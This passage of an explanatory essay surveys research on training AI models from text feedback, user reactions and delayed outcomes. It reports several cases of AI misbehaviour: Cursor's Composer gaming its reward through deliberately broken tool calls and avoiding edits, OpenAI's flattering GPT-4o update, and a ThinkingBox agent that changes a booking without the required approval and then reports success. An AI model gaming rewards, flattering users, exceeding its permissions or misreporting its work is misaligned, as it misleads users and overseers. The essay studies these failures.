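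The critic was about 30 times larger than the model being trained, so part of the gain may be skill transferred from a stronger model. A company training the best model in the world has no stronger model to use as a critic. The gains were also much smaller in math than on puzzles, and the puzzles used for testing closely resembled those used for training.

The writing scores are the only ones in the table for work without an objective check. They come from model judges, and a model can learn to satisfy a judge's preferences without writing better. Nearly all other studies of learning from text measure success with a verifier, even when they make little use of one in training. They show that text can speed up learning on checkable tasks, but are much weaker evidence about other tasks. Researchers have also applied self-distillation to users' replies, which are usually harder to confirm than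 error messages.

The form of a correction also matters. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on 282 math problems. In one version, the feedback was a complete reference solution. In another, a larger model with access to the reference solution wrote a critique that repeated the correct steps of the small model's attempt word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. On 30 other problems, the small model averaged 35.8% after learning from these critiques, 30.6% after learning from reference solutions and 19.7% after GRPO.

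Reference solutions worked less well because they are written differently from the model's own attempt. When shown a reference solution, the model gives a lower probability to nearly every token it wrote, including the correct ones, which makes real corrections hard to distinguish from differences of style. The critic had to copy the correct steps for the same reason. When it only noted that a step was correct, the model still became less likely to repeat it. If this holds for agents doing office work, an editor's marks on a draft would teach an agent more than a rewrite by the editor.

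The difference between the two kinds of feedback amounts to about one and a half of the 30 test problems. Kara and Ersoy also used these problems to pick the best point in each training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Blame for early choices

SDPO scores each token separately, so it can fail to penalize the decision that caused a failure. Suppose an agent chooses an airline whose site rejects foreign cards, then spends 40 steps trying to pay. With the error message in its context, the model may assign much lower probability to those payment steps but nearly the same probability to the choice of airline. That choice then gets an advantage close to zero, although it caused the failure.

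*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that this flaw can make a model settle on a worse strategy. In its example task, which has two steps and three possible actions, reading the feedback changes the model's probabilities only at the second step, and only after certain first steps. SDPO's update assigns no credit to the first step, so the model never changes how it chooses that step, and its average reward stays at 1/3. An update that also credits each action for what happens later reaches an average of 2/5.

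They also prove that imitating a better set of answers can make a model worse. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer (worth 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (worth 0.5) 80% of the time and a bad one (worth 0) 19% of the time, for an average of 0.41. When it can see the feedback, it gives excellent answers 50% of the time, mediocre ones 1% and bad ones 49%, for an average of about 0.51. A small step of an idealized SDPO update toward these answers mostly makes mediocre answers rarer. Because bad answers start out 19 times as common as excellent ones, they gain most of the probability that mediocre answers lose, and the average falls to about 0.37.

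The proofs use constructed cases and don't show how often similar ones occur. Agrawal and colleagues designed a method, DistIL, that avoids both problems. In their own runs on LiveCodeBench, GRPO scored 40.5%, SDPO 46.7% and DistIL 48.2%. This supports the gain Hübotter and colleagues reported, and suggests that using the feedback at all matters more than fixing these two flaws, at least for problems that take a single answer. The flaws could matter more for an agent that works for a hundred turns, because it has many more chances to make an early mistake.

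The same team tried training a small model on 738 math problems that it had failed on all 512 attempts. The model learned nothing from them with GRPO, as expected from the method's formula, but with DistIL it learned enough to score highest on most of the competition tests that followed. However, someone had to supply a full correct solution to every problem as feedback.

A related weakness, according to Patel, is that scoring the steps an agent takes after a mistake teaches the model little, because it would never have taken those steps if it had seen the feedback. One proposed remedy is for the model to rewrite the attempt from the mistake onward and learn from the corrected version.

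### Agents that act over many turns

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, tested these methods on agents that handle customer service requests or write code to operate everyday apps. Some agents learned from rewards, and others learned only from the environment's responses, such as the output of a tool. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | Customer service (at least one success in four attempts) | Apps (tasks completed) |
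|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 22.6% |
| SDPO, environment's responses | 36.8% | 25.0% |
| SDPO, with outcomes and correct answers added | 30.6% | 19.1% |
| GRPO, rewards | 39.1% | 32.1% |
| SELF, environment's responses | 43.2% | 35.7% |

SDPO barely improved on the untrained model and did clearly worse than GRPO. Adding success labels and correct answers to its feedback made the agent worse than before training, though the experiments don't establish why.

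A related experiment may explain SDPO's small gain. Guo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, by self-distillation alone. It handled 29.4% of the customer service requests without the feedback in view and 30.1% with it, so the feedback added almost nothing that self-distillation could train into the model. Their method, SELF, also trains the model to predict how the environment will respond to each action. This raised the success rate to 38.7% without the feedback in view and 46.7% with it. Training the model only to predict responses left it worse than before training.

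The agent trained with SELF received no rewards, yet it outperformed the one trained with GRPO, which did receive them. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the comparison between two laboratories, and the agent with the better way of learning did better. The test would have been fairer if the GRPO agent had also learned to predict responses, since a developer can combine the two methods. The models were also small, and the feedback was high quality because a tool's output accurately records what the tool did, whereas a user's complaint may be mistaken.

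The experiment also casts some doubt on Patel's expectation that self-distillation preserves a model's other knowledge. SDPO lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 34.4% to 31.0%, while GRPO and SELF hardly changed it. Hübotter and colleagues had found that SDPO caused slightly less forgetting than GRPO, so the amount of forgetting may depend on the task or the quality of the feedback.

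### Learning from failures alone

Some agents learn from feedback without changing their weights, by writing down lessons to consult later. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, Harbin Institute of Technology, 2026) tested three such systems with ten models on simulated housework, customer service, web browsing and online shopping. Each model worked through tasks it had already failed three times. It could learn only from failed attempts, and the researchers hid the verifier's verdicts from it.

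The lessons helped agents solve some of the tasks they had failed but rarely improved their results on new ones. In web browsing, agents solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of the tasks they had failed, while most of their scores on new tasks stayed level or fell. In online shopping, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on new tasks fell from 31.1% to 23.8%. A few agents improved on new tasks, but a much longer run of 800 housework tasks brought no lasting gains.

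One reason is that agents often misunderstood why they had failed. Annotators reviewed lessons from two of the models and found that 25% to 53% of the lessons, depending on the model and task, overlooked the real cause of the failure or invented one. In one task, an agent had to look at a statue under a lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there to look for the lamp and ran out of steps. It then recorded its exhaustive search as a successful strategy.

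When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had confirmed as correct, the agents solved slightly more of the tasks they had failed before. On new tasks, they still did no better than agents without lessons in four of five setups. Many of the correct lessons were too specific to the task they came from.

The researchers then varied what one model, Qwen3.5-27B, could learn from. Showing it the verifier's verdict and the requirements it had missed helped a little, as did letting it return to a failed task to investigate. Learning from successful attempts helped much more. This fits the SDPO result that error messages were most useful alongside an attempt that worked. An agent can copy a complete procedure from a successful attempt but can learn from a failure only that it did something wrong.

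The comparison has an important flaw, because the successes came from tasks that the model had solved in all three attempts, and the failures came from tasks that it had never solved. Easier tasks may yield lessons that apply more widely. Agents that write notes may also learn differently from models that change their weights. But to learn from successes, an agent or its developer must know which attempts succeeded. In this study the benchmarks' verifiers identified the successes, so even the agents that never saw a verdict relied on the verifiers.

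## What agents have learned from their users

A company can find out which of its agents' attempts succeeded by watching which work users keep, without needing a benchmark. Patel believes that this feedback is valuable and that companies mostly waste it. Several companies and universities have now trained models on it and published the results.

A model trained this way can become more capable, for example by learning to fix bugs it used to get wrong. It can also learn to suit its users better, for example by writing shorter replies because they like them, which may not make it more capable. Most of the published figures measure what users do, such as how often they accept a suggestion, and either kind of improvement can raise them.

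### Learning when to say nothing

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average:

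0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest average reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance.

This kind of training needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, since the current version might not make the suggestions that users reacted to in an older one. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions to it and trains again every one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

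If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changes. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would make 790, and users would accept 38.4% of them, or about 303. Programmers would get about the same amount of useful help with about 210 fewer interruptions. That is an improvement, and judging when a guess is likely to be right is a skill, but the figures are not evidence that the model writes better code. GitHub's Copilot pursued the same goal in 2022 with a small separate model, which used 11 features of the situation to score suggestions and hid those that scored below 15%.

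Tencent's code-completion tool, CodeBuddy, learns from the code programmers end up with, as well as from whether they accept its suggestions. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. When the tool makes a suggestion, the researchers record the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on, they treat whatever code is now between those two parts as the right answer. Another model trims it to the length of a sensible suggestion, and a filter removes errors and passwords. The tool then learns to produce that code directly. Such data can teach a model something it didn't know, because a programmer who rejects a suggestion and writes the correct line has supplied the solution.

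Over five months, as Dong and colleagues improved this process, the acceptance rate among Tencent Cloud's programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. It rose from 25.0% to 37.6% among users outside the company, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own staff. Inside the company, the acceptance rate grew by about 39% in relative terms, while the tool's share of all code grew by only about 9%, from 35.2% to 38.3%. This suggests that the new model, like Tab, makes fewer or shorter suggestions. Its training data deliberately included cases where it should suggest nothing.

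More than 10,000 people used the tool each day, making an average of 273 requests each, but the main training set had 50,000 examples, equal to less than 2% of one day's requests. In a separate test on Python, the model's code kept getting closer to reference code from real use as the data grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. So there was more to learn from the discarded requests, but a small, clean selection was enough for most of the published gain.

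### Retraining an agent every five hours

Cursor's agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands at a user's request, so its successes are harder to identify than those of a code completion, which takes a second to judge. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor was releasing new versions of Composer as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs its own benchmarks and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse.

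Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that these environments reproduce a programmer's computer well but not the programmer, and that training on real use removes the need to simulate the programmer.

They tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
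| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

A controlled comparison with real users is good evidence that the training had an effect, but the effect on the quality of the work looks small. If the figures are relative and users kept 80% of edits before, they would now keep about 82%. Some of the drop in complaints may also come from the shorter wait.

Composer also found ways to get a better reward without doing better work. Cursor at first threw out any example with an incorrect tool call. The agent learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits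 fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

Both tricks resemble what Cursor wanted from Tab, its completion tool. A completion tool should stay silent when it is unsure, and it can learn this if silence earns a reward of zero. But an agent with an assigned task can exploit the same reward by avoiding the work.

Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking is more likely in real use than in simulation but easier to detect, because users trying to get work done will notice it. They treat each case as a bug report on the reward. But users might not complain about an agent that asks slightly too many sensible questions, so this approach also requires someone to watch the right measure, as the team did when the number of edits fell.

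### What 125,528 coding sessions contained

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* contains the most detailed study of users' reactions. The team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior software engineers at its own company worked with a coding assistant. A model labeled each user reply as positive, neutral or negative toward what the assistant had just done. It had to quote the words that supported its label and choose neutral when in doubt. It also recorded whether the user was fair, since an engineer may reject work that followed the instructions exactly.

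Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers usually went on to the next request when the assistant had done well, and told it when it had done badly. The judge assigned 81.8% of the negative labels with high confidence. More than half of the complaints were about errors in carrying out the work, and another fifth were about misunderstandings.

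The neutral replies may still contain information that a judge of text can't find. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 people as they read chatbots' answers. With these signals added, a reward model predicted which answers people preferred with 64% accuracy, up from 55%. But not every signal from users helps. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that a chat model's developers tried many, including emoji reactions and requests for a new answer. They kept two: the predicted chances that a user would continue the conversation and would give a thumbs-up. They used these only to select training examples, and the paper calls the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

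The Qwen Team first used its labels to adjust how much the model learned from each part of a session. With plain fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate everything the assistant did, the model averaged 41.8% on three SWE-bench benchmarks. Reducing the weight of work that users had criticized to 80% of normal raised the average to 44.4%. Reducing it to 50% lowered the average to 35.1%, and leaving the work out gave 37.2%. An assistant that ends up with the wrong result often reads the right files and runs sensible commands along the way, so removing its work also removes good examples.

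Reweighting can only make the model imitate a mistake less. The team therefore turned to a form of preference training, which can also push the model away from one:

1. It divides each session into spans. A span is the assistant's work in response to one request, with the label from the user's next reply.
2. For each positive or negative span, it computes a score: ln(probability of the span under the current model / its probability before training).
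3. It compares the score with a running average across spans.
4. It adjusts the model to raise the scores of positive spans and lower those of negative ones. The push is strongest for scores near the average and fades as they move away in the desired direction.
5. It trains the model to imitate neutral spans as usual.

For example, if training has halved the probability of a span, its score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Because the push in step 4 fades, training doesn't go entirely toward making one bad span less and less likely.

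The method beat plain fine-tuning on all five benchmarks. Scores rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, from 14.8% to 28.1% on Aone-bench, an internal software engineering benchmark, and by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. On tasks that both models failed to solve, an AI reviewer found that the model trained with the method wasted less effort and explained its problems better.

These are gains in capability by the usual standard, because the scores depended on whether the code passed tests, not on users' approval. The largest gain was on the internal benchmark, which covers the company's own kind of work, and the company's engineers had supplied the reactions. This is suggestive because it is what Patel would expect.

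The main weakness is that the results compare the methods with one another and not with the model before training. Imitating old sessions can make a model worse. When researchers at ETH Zurich fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on logged chatbot answers, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. Those answers came partly from older and weaker models, which may not be true of the Qwen Team's sessions. Still, some of the 5.6-point difference on SWE-bench Verified could be damage that preference training avoided. The study does show that users' reactions contain usable information about code quality that the rest of the session lacks.

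The team calls users the most faithful verifiers, though others could call their feedback unverifiable. Either way, the team needed a model judge to turn half a million replies into labels, and the judge's mistakes also went into the training.

### Learning from the next message

Labels of this kind leave out most of what a user writes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, by Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026), instead applies self-distillation to the user's next message, so the model learns to answer as it would have if it had already seen that message. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model answers yes but adds a phrase. The user objects that they wanted only one word. Training then discourages the extra words but not the "yes".

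The method doesn't need a judge to decide which replies count as feedback. If the user's next message is unrelated, such as a multiplication problem, it hardly changes the probability the model assigns to its earlier answer, so almost no training takes place.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations with ChatGPT's older models. They used a curated collection that keeps about 3% of a larger set, chosen because the users had expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. For comparison, they also trained one model on the same number of conversations picked at random. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

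| Test | Before | Curated chats | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, math and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Unlike the Qwen Team's study, this one compares the model with itself before training, and it found small gains from curated chats. The conversations mostly taught models how people like to be answered. Random chats made the model better at following instructions and pleasing readers, but slightly worse at math and coding. Qwen3-4B showed a larger split, even with curated chats. Its score for preferred answers rose from 37.9 to 46.1, while its score for math and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

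The method is much faster at learning one person's taste. Kleine Buening and colleagues had a model play a user who liked short, casual replies for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new preferences. This adaptability could also weaken the model's safety training, because the method can't distinguish a reasonable request from an attempt to talk the model out of that training.

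*OpenClaw-RL* uses a model judge to extract evaluative and directive signals from a user's reply. The judge votes several times on whether the agent's action was good, bad or neither, and the majority vote becomes an ordinary reward. The judge also condenses any usable correction into a short hint for self-distillation. A reply such as "thanks, looks good" contains no correction, so it provides only a reward.

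Wang and colleagues tested the system on three users simulated by a language model: a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted the agent as adapted once its first reply had satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. When the three users shared one model, adapting took an average of 10.3 sessions with both signals, 14.1 with the evaluative signal alone and 29.7 with the directive signal alone. Corrections contain more detail, but too few of the users' replies included one for the agent to learn quickly from corrections alone.

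The agent learned nothing about how to do the work better. The math problems were at grade-school level, and the users' wishes concerned style. A program could have checked most of these wishes, since the teaching assistant was satisfied by any grading of at least 100 tokens and the teacher by phrases such as "well done!" The experiment also weakens the case for changing an agent's weights, because training took 15.0 sessions when each user had a separate model, and two systems that only kept notes on the user took 15.1.

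### The flattering update

OpenAI has had the best-known failure with user feedback. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The signal looked useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, including better use of users' saved memories and recent data, weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI has not separated the effects of these changes, so the ratings were probably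 one cause among several.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. They included no test for flattery, and in a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Many people like flattery, so its effect on the ratings did not average out as random misclicks would have. People also rate an answer by how they feel when they read it. Someone who is warmly encouraged to quit their job may rate the answer highly and regret the decision months later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

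Supporters of the verifier view can point out that user ratings did harm once they outweighed a stronger check, but users also helped expose the problem. OpenAI monitored how people used the model and what they reported for the first two days after the release, and by the end of that weekend the fault was clear. Users' complaints in their own words were a better guide to it than their ratings.

### Thanks for a failed task

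Cursor's users corrected its agent more reliably than ChatGPT's users corrected ChatGPT, possibly because programmers can run the code an agent gives them. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when simulated users can't see the result. Every night, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, trained on the attempts from that day that a judge had accepted.

In the first setting, an online shop, the shopper knew whether the agent had bought the right product. A separate model judged each attempt by reading the shopper's reaction. In one case, the shopper asked for loafers and the agent bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave this reaction the top score. On the first night, three of five agents learned from one to three such failures. Their scores fell from about 13 out of 100 to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

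Kongsilp then had the judge check first whether the shopper had given a clear verdict. Four of five new agents reached 53 to 60 after two weeks, compared with 63 for agents that learned from the true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, so those four agents had little to learn from, and by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. The agents trained on true outcomes were still at about 62.

In the second setting, customer service, customers could see the conversation but not the company's database. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Reading the reactions better could not have helped, because the customers didn't know that the agent had failed, and finding that out required checking the database.

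Larger models would probably be less affected by a few bad lessons, and Kongsilp wrote the shoppers' behavior, including how often they were polite about failure. But real customers can't see a company's database either, and users now see only a summary of much of the work agents do.

Even the agents that learned from true outcomes gained less skill than their scores suggest. One model completed a purchase in 19% of its test tasks before training and in 99% afterward. It had learned to press the "Buy Now" button, but the products it bought matched the requests no better, scoring an average of 63 out of 100 compared with 67 before training.

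### Better work or better-liked work

The clearest gains in capability come from coding, where the Qwen Team's method improved scores on independent tests. Chat data has produced small gains in capability at best. The improvements in acceptance at Cursor and Tencent reflect a mix of capability and taste, and a good part of them seems to come from offering fewer suggestions. Models learn users' taste fastest, within a few dozen exchanges, although the evidence for that speed comes from simulated users with simple preferences.

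Patel might fairly reply that fit is much of what he means by capability. But these studies don't cover the hard case in his argument, learning the habits of one office from the few people who work there. Cursor and Tencent pool the reactions of thousands of people, and Cursor was still exploring how to tailor Composer to particular organizations.

The studies also don't compare user feedback with its alternatives. *The Verification Horizon* reports gains from better test monitoring and from user feedback, but with different models and baselines, so it doesn't show which was the better use of effort. A fair test would be a small version of the two-laboratory thought experiment that uses the engineers' tasks and reactions and has other engineers judge the results blind.

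Cursor has run a working feedback loop for longer than most of its competitors, yet in *Composer 2.5* it hopes to get "a major leap in model capability" from a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times the computing power. The plan also includes the company's data, but Cursor evidently doesn't think that more reactions to the existing model would be enough.

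## Tasks whose results come late and cannot be repeated

Users react to most of an agent's work within minutes or days. Other results take months and come only once, such as when a court decides a case, a candidate wins or loses an election, or a new shop closes or survives. These outcomes are undisputed, so they are as accurate as any verifier. Patel argues that agents will still learn little from them, because a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable. In a grindable task, many copies of an agent can attempt the task in parallel from the same starting point, in a simulator that always responds to the same actions in the same way.

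GRPO, the standard training method, depends on this kind of repetition because it compares several attempts at one task. With a single attempt, the group's mean equals that attempt's reward, so the advantage is r − r = 0 and the model learns nothing, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. Older methods that use a second model in place of the group average can learn from single attempts, but the second model must first train on many attempts at similar tasks.

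### Why computer use lagged

Patel's main evidence is computer use, the work an agent does through ordinary websites and desktop programs. By June 2026, agents had improved much more slowly at these tasks than at mathematics and programming, even though anyone can see whether an agent ordered the right item from Etsy or submitted a tax return. A developer can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of a repository, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practicing the same checkout on its site.

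The cost of practice tasks fits this explanation. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), Kourabi and the analyst Dylan Patel described how companies obtain them. One automated process turned 450,000 code changes into 21,336 tasks with working tests. Specialist companies also hired programmers to build imitations of websites such as DoorDash's, at about $20,000 per site, and OpenAI bought hundreds.

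But at these prices, a lack of copies may not be all that held agents back. Three hundred sites at $20,000 each cost $6 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size, so it could have bought thousands. The copies may have been too crude for agents to learn much from, or something else may have limited the agents.

The obstacle is also partly commercial. Kourabi and Patel explain that Amazon has a reason to keep agents out, because shoppers who send an agent never see its advertisements, and that OpenAI was negotiating for access. Google offers a weak test of whether a lack of replayable software is the main limit. It owns Gmail, Docs and Maps, so it doesn't need imitations of them, and it should have had an early lead in computer use if that lack were the main limit. But Google was using less of its computing power for reinforcement learning than its rivals and had not yet made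 much use of the advantage.

Patel names two other possible causes. Models' early training includes much less good visual material than text, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so a long session on a screen quickly fills the context window. Companies may also put more effort into code. According to Kourabi and Patel, coding environments were in the highest demand.

Scores have risen since June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports further improvement in computer use. So "slow" no longer describes the field well. GPT-6 Astra did score higher, at 98%, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, but the two percentages are not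 on a common scale, and a newer benchmark usually leaves more room for improvement.

The gains don't show which explanation was right, because better copies, better vision and more training would all raise the score. The benchmark also can measure computer use only where someone has already made it replayable, because a fair comparison requires giving every model the same tasks from the same starting point.

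### How many trials a strategy needs

Suppose an agent advises people who open shops, and a shop counts as a success if it is profitable after six months. One strategy succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. How many shops must try each strategy before the agent can tell which is better?

A common standard in statistics allows a 5% chance of announcing a difference when none exists, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For two success rates p and q, the number of trials of each strategy is about:

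n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. Here n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25)/0.01, or about 384. The two strategies together need 768 trials, and if each six-month trial starts when the last one ends, they take 384 years. Smaller differences take much longer to detect:

| Success rates | Trials of each strategy | Years, one trial at a time |
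|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 | 17 |
| 70% and 50% | 90 | 90 |
| 60% and 50% | 384 | 384 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 | 1,560 |

The 384 years come mostly from having only one shop at a time, and very little from the delay in each result. A retail chain with 768 shops could run every trial at once and have its answer in six months. Similarly, if each attempt took an hour on a computer, a thousand copies of the agent could make a thousand attempts in an hour. With one shop, the customers and the competition would also change over the course of the trials. Patel notes that learning in a changing world that nobody can reset is a known open problem in reinforcement learning.

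Youden's index, J, measures how far a verifier is above chance. Suppose we judge a shop's strategy by whether the shop makes a profit, and the better strategy is profitable 60% of the time and the worse one 50%. Then J is only 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.1, even if the accountant never misreports the profit. Luck makes profit a very noisy verifier of strategy. Training can in theory work despite that much noise, but only with an enormous number of attempts, which shops can't supply.

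The calculation is limited because it counts only final outcomes. It applies equally to people, yet entrepreneurs choose strategies without opening 768 shops because they also learn from what happens along the way. A shopkeeper sees which shelves customers ignore, hears why they leave, and can compare this with what other shopkeepers have said. An agent that used such details as well as a person does would need far fewer trials.

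This makes the example awkward for both sides of the main dispute. In the two-laboratory thought experiment, the laboratory with reliable verifiers would gain nothing here because the profit figures were already reliable. The laboratory with better learning methods would gain something, but only by learning from details beyond the yes-or-no result, and nobody can confirm most of those details. A developer could also reward the agent for an early sign of success, such as first-week sales. That would give many more results, but an agent can raise first-week sales by selling everything at a loss.

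### Copies of business software

Microsoft's ThinkingBox offers a way to practice office work that an agent could never practice on real customers. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe its replicas of the software used in five settings, including an online shop, a travel company and a car insurer. An attempt runs as follows:

1. A program creates a private copy of the company's databases, always in the same starting state.
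2. A language model plays a customer or employee. It makes a request and reveals some facts only if the agent asks for them.
3. The agent looks up and changes records with its tools, and has to follow a written company policy of up to 3,700 words.
4. A program compares the final databases with the expected ones. A missing, wrong or unnecessary change makes the attempt fail.

The agent can take any route to the right result. A few tasks also require a model judge to approve its final message.

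The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 187 tasks and tested it on 507 others. Training took 50 steps, each scheduled to use 18 groups of eight attempts, for a total of 7,200 attempts, or about 38 per task.

PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Microsoft's account, gives the results for 20 attempts at each test task:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
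|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

In one test task, a traveling employee asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy allows this change only with a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and reported that it had dealt with the request. After training, it never changed the booking, and in 19 attempts all the records were correct.

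Training made the model more reliable but slightly reduced the range of tasks it could sometimes solve. This is partly because Li and colleagues left out tasks that the model almost never solved, which give GRPO no signal. The gains of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, also depended on existing skill. Its success rate rose from 20% to 42% on shop tasks, but only from 2.3% to 3.4% on a consulting firm's internal support tasks, which it had almost always failed.

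The test tasks were new but not very different from the training tasks. PyTorchKR points out that Microsoft's blog post calls them a test on different domains, while the notes published with the code describe the same kinds of workflow as in training and disclaim any result on different domains. The description in the notes is safer to rely on because it claims less.

ThinkingBox supplies both repetition and a verifier, so its experiment can't show which of the two had been missing. The verifier had to be added because a real company's database records what an agent did but not what it should have done. Someone had to work out the correct final records for every task. The desktop agents are better evidence because they improved with replayable virtual desktops and a noisy judge. For tasks that an agent sometimes solves, repetition with a weak verifier can be enough for progress.

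ThinkingBox also allows a rough check of whether poor vision explains slow progress. Its agents use text commands and never look at a screen, so neither scarce visual data nor bulky video can explain their failures. The best model in PyTorchKR's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, still succeeded in only 67% of attempts. Li and colleagues analyzed 14 models and attribute about 80% of failures mainly to trouble with tools, such as not recovering from an error message or a failed search. Vision may still matter a great deal on real screens, but office work is hard for agents even when it requires no vision.

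The replicas leave out much of real business. The simulated customer is cooperative and never changes goals. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the agent can tell the customer something false and still pass, because the grading checks only the records. Every task also ends with the conversation, so ThinkingBox makes unrepeatable work repeatable but does not help with results that come late. For example, the database includes a guest's refund but not whether the guest books again next year.

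### Forecasts with known answers

Developers can avoid the wait by training a model on old forecasting questions. They can take a question that someone might have asked last January, such as whether a central bank would cut interest rates by June, and show the model only what had been published by that January. The model gives a probability, and the training program scores it immediately because June has passed.

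A suitable reward is based on the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast of 70% that the bank will cut rates, the reward is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if it does and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it doesn't. With this formula, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its actual estimate of the probability. For example, if events of a certain kind happen 60% of the time, a model that always forecasts 60% averages a reward of 0.76, while one that always forecasts 100% averages 0.60.

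The model can answer the interest-rate question eight times, but the event happens only once, so all eight answers are scored against the same outcome. If the bank surprised everyone by cutting rates, GRPO will favor a reckless forecast of 90%, which earns 0.99, over a sensible one of 30%, which earns 0.51. More attempts at that question would only strengthen that preference. Luck averages out over many different questions if they are fairly independent. A thousand questions about the effects of one recession may contain little more information than a few.

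Forecasting therefore gives immediate feedback, and it uses many different events instead of repeating one. The historical record was already accurate, but training lacked fast feedback and a large enough sample. That problem is closer to Patel's diagnosis than to a shortage of verifiers.

However, the supply of questions is limited. If a model read about the outcome during earlier training, it gets rewarded for remembering it. Developers therefore need events from after the model's training data ends, and there are few of these for a model trained on recent news. Search results can also leak the answer, for example if someone updated a page after the event.

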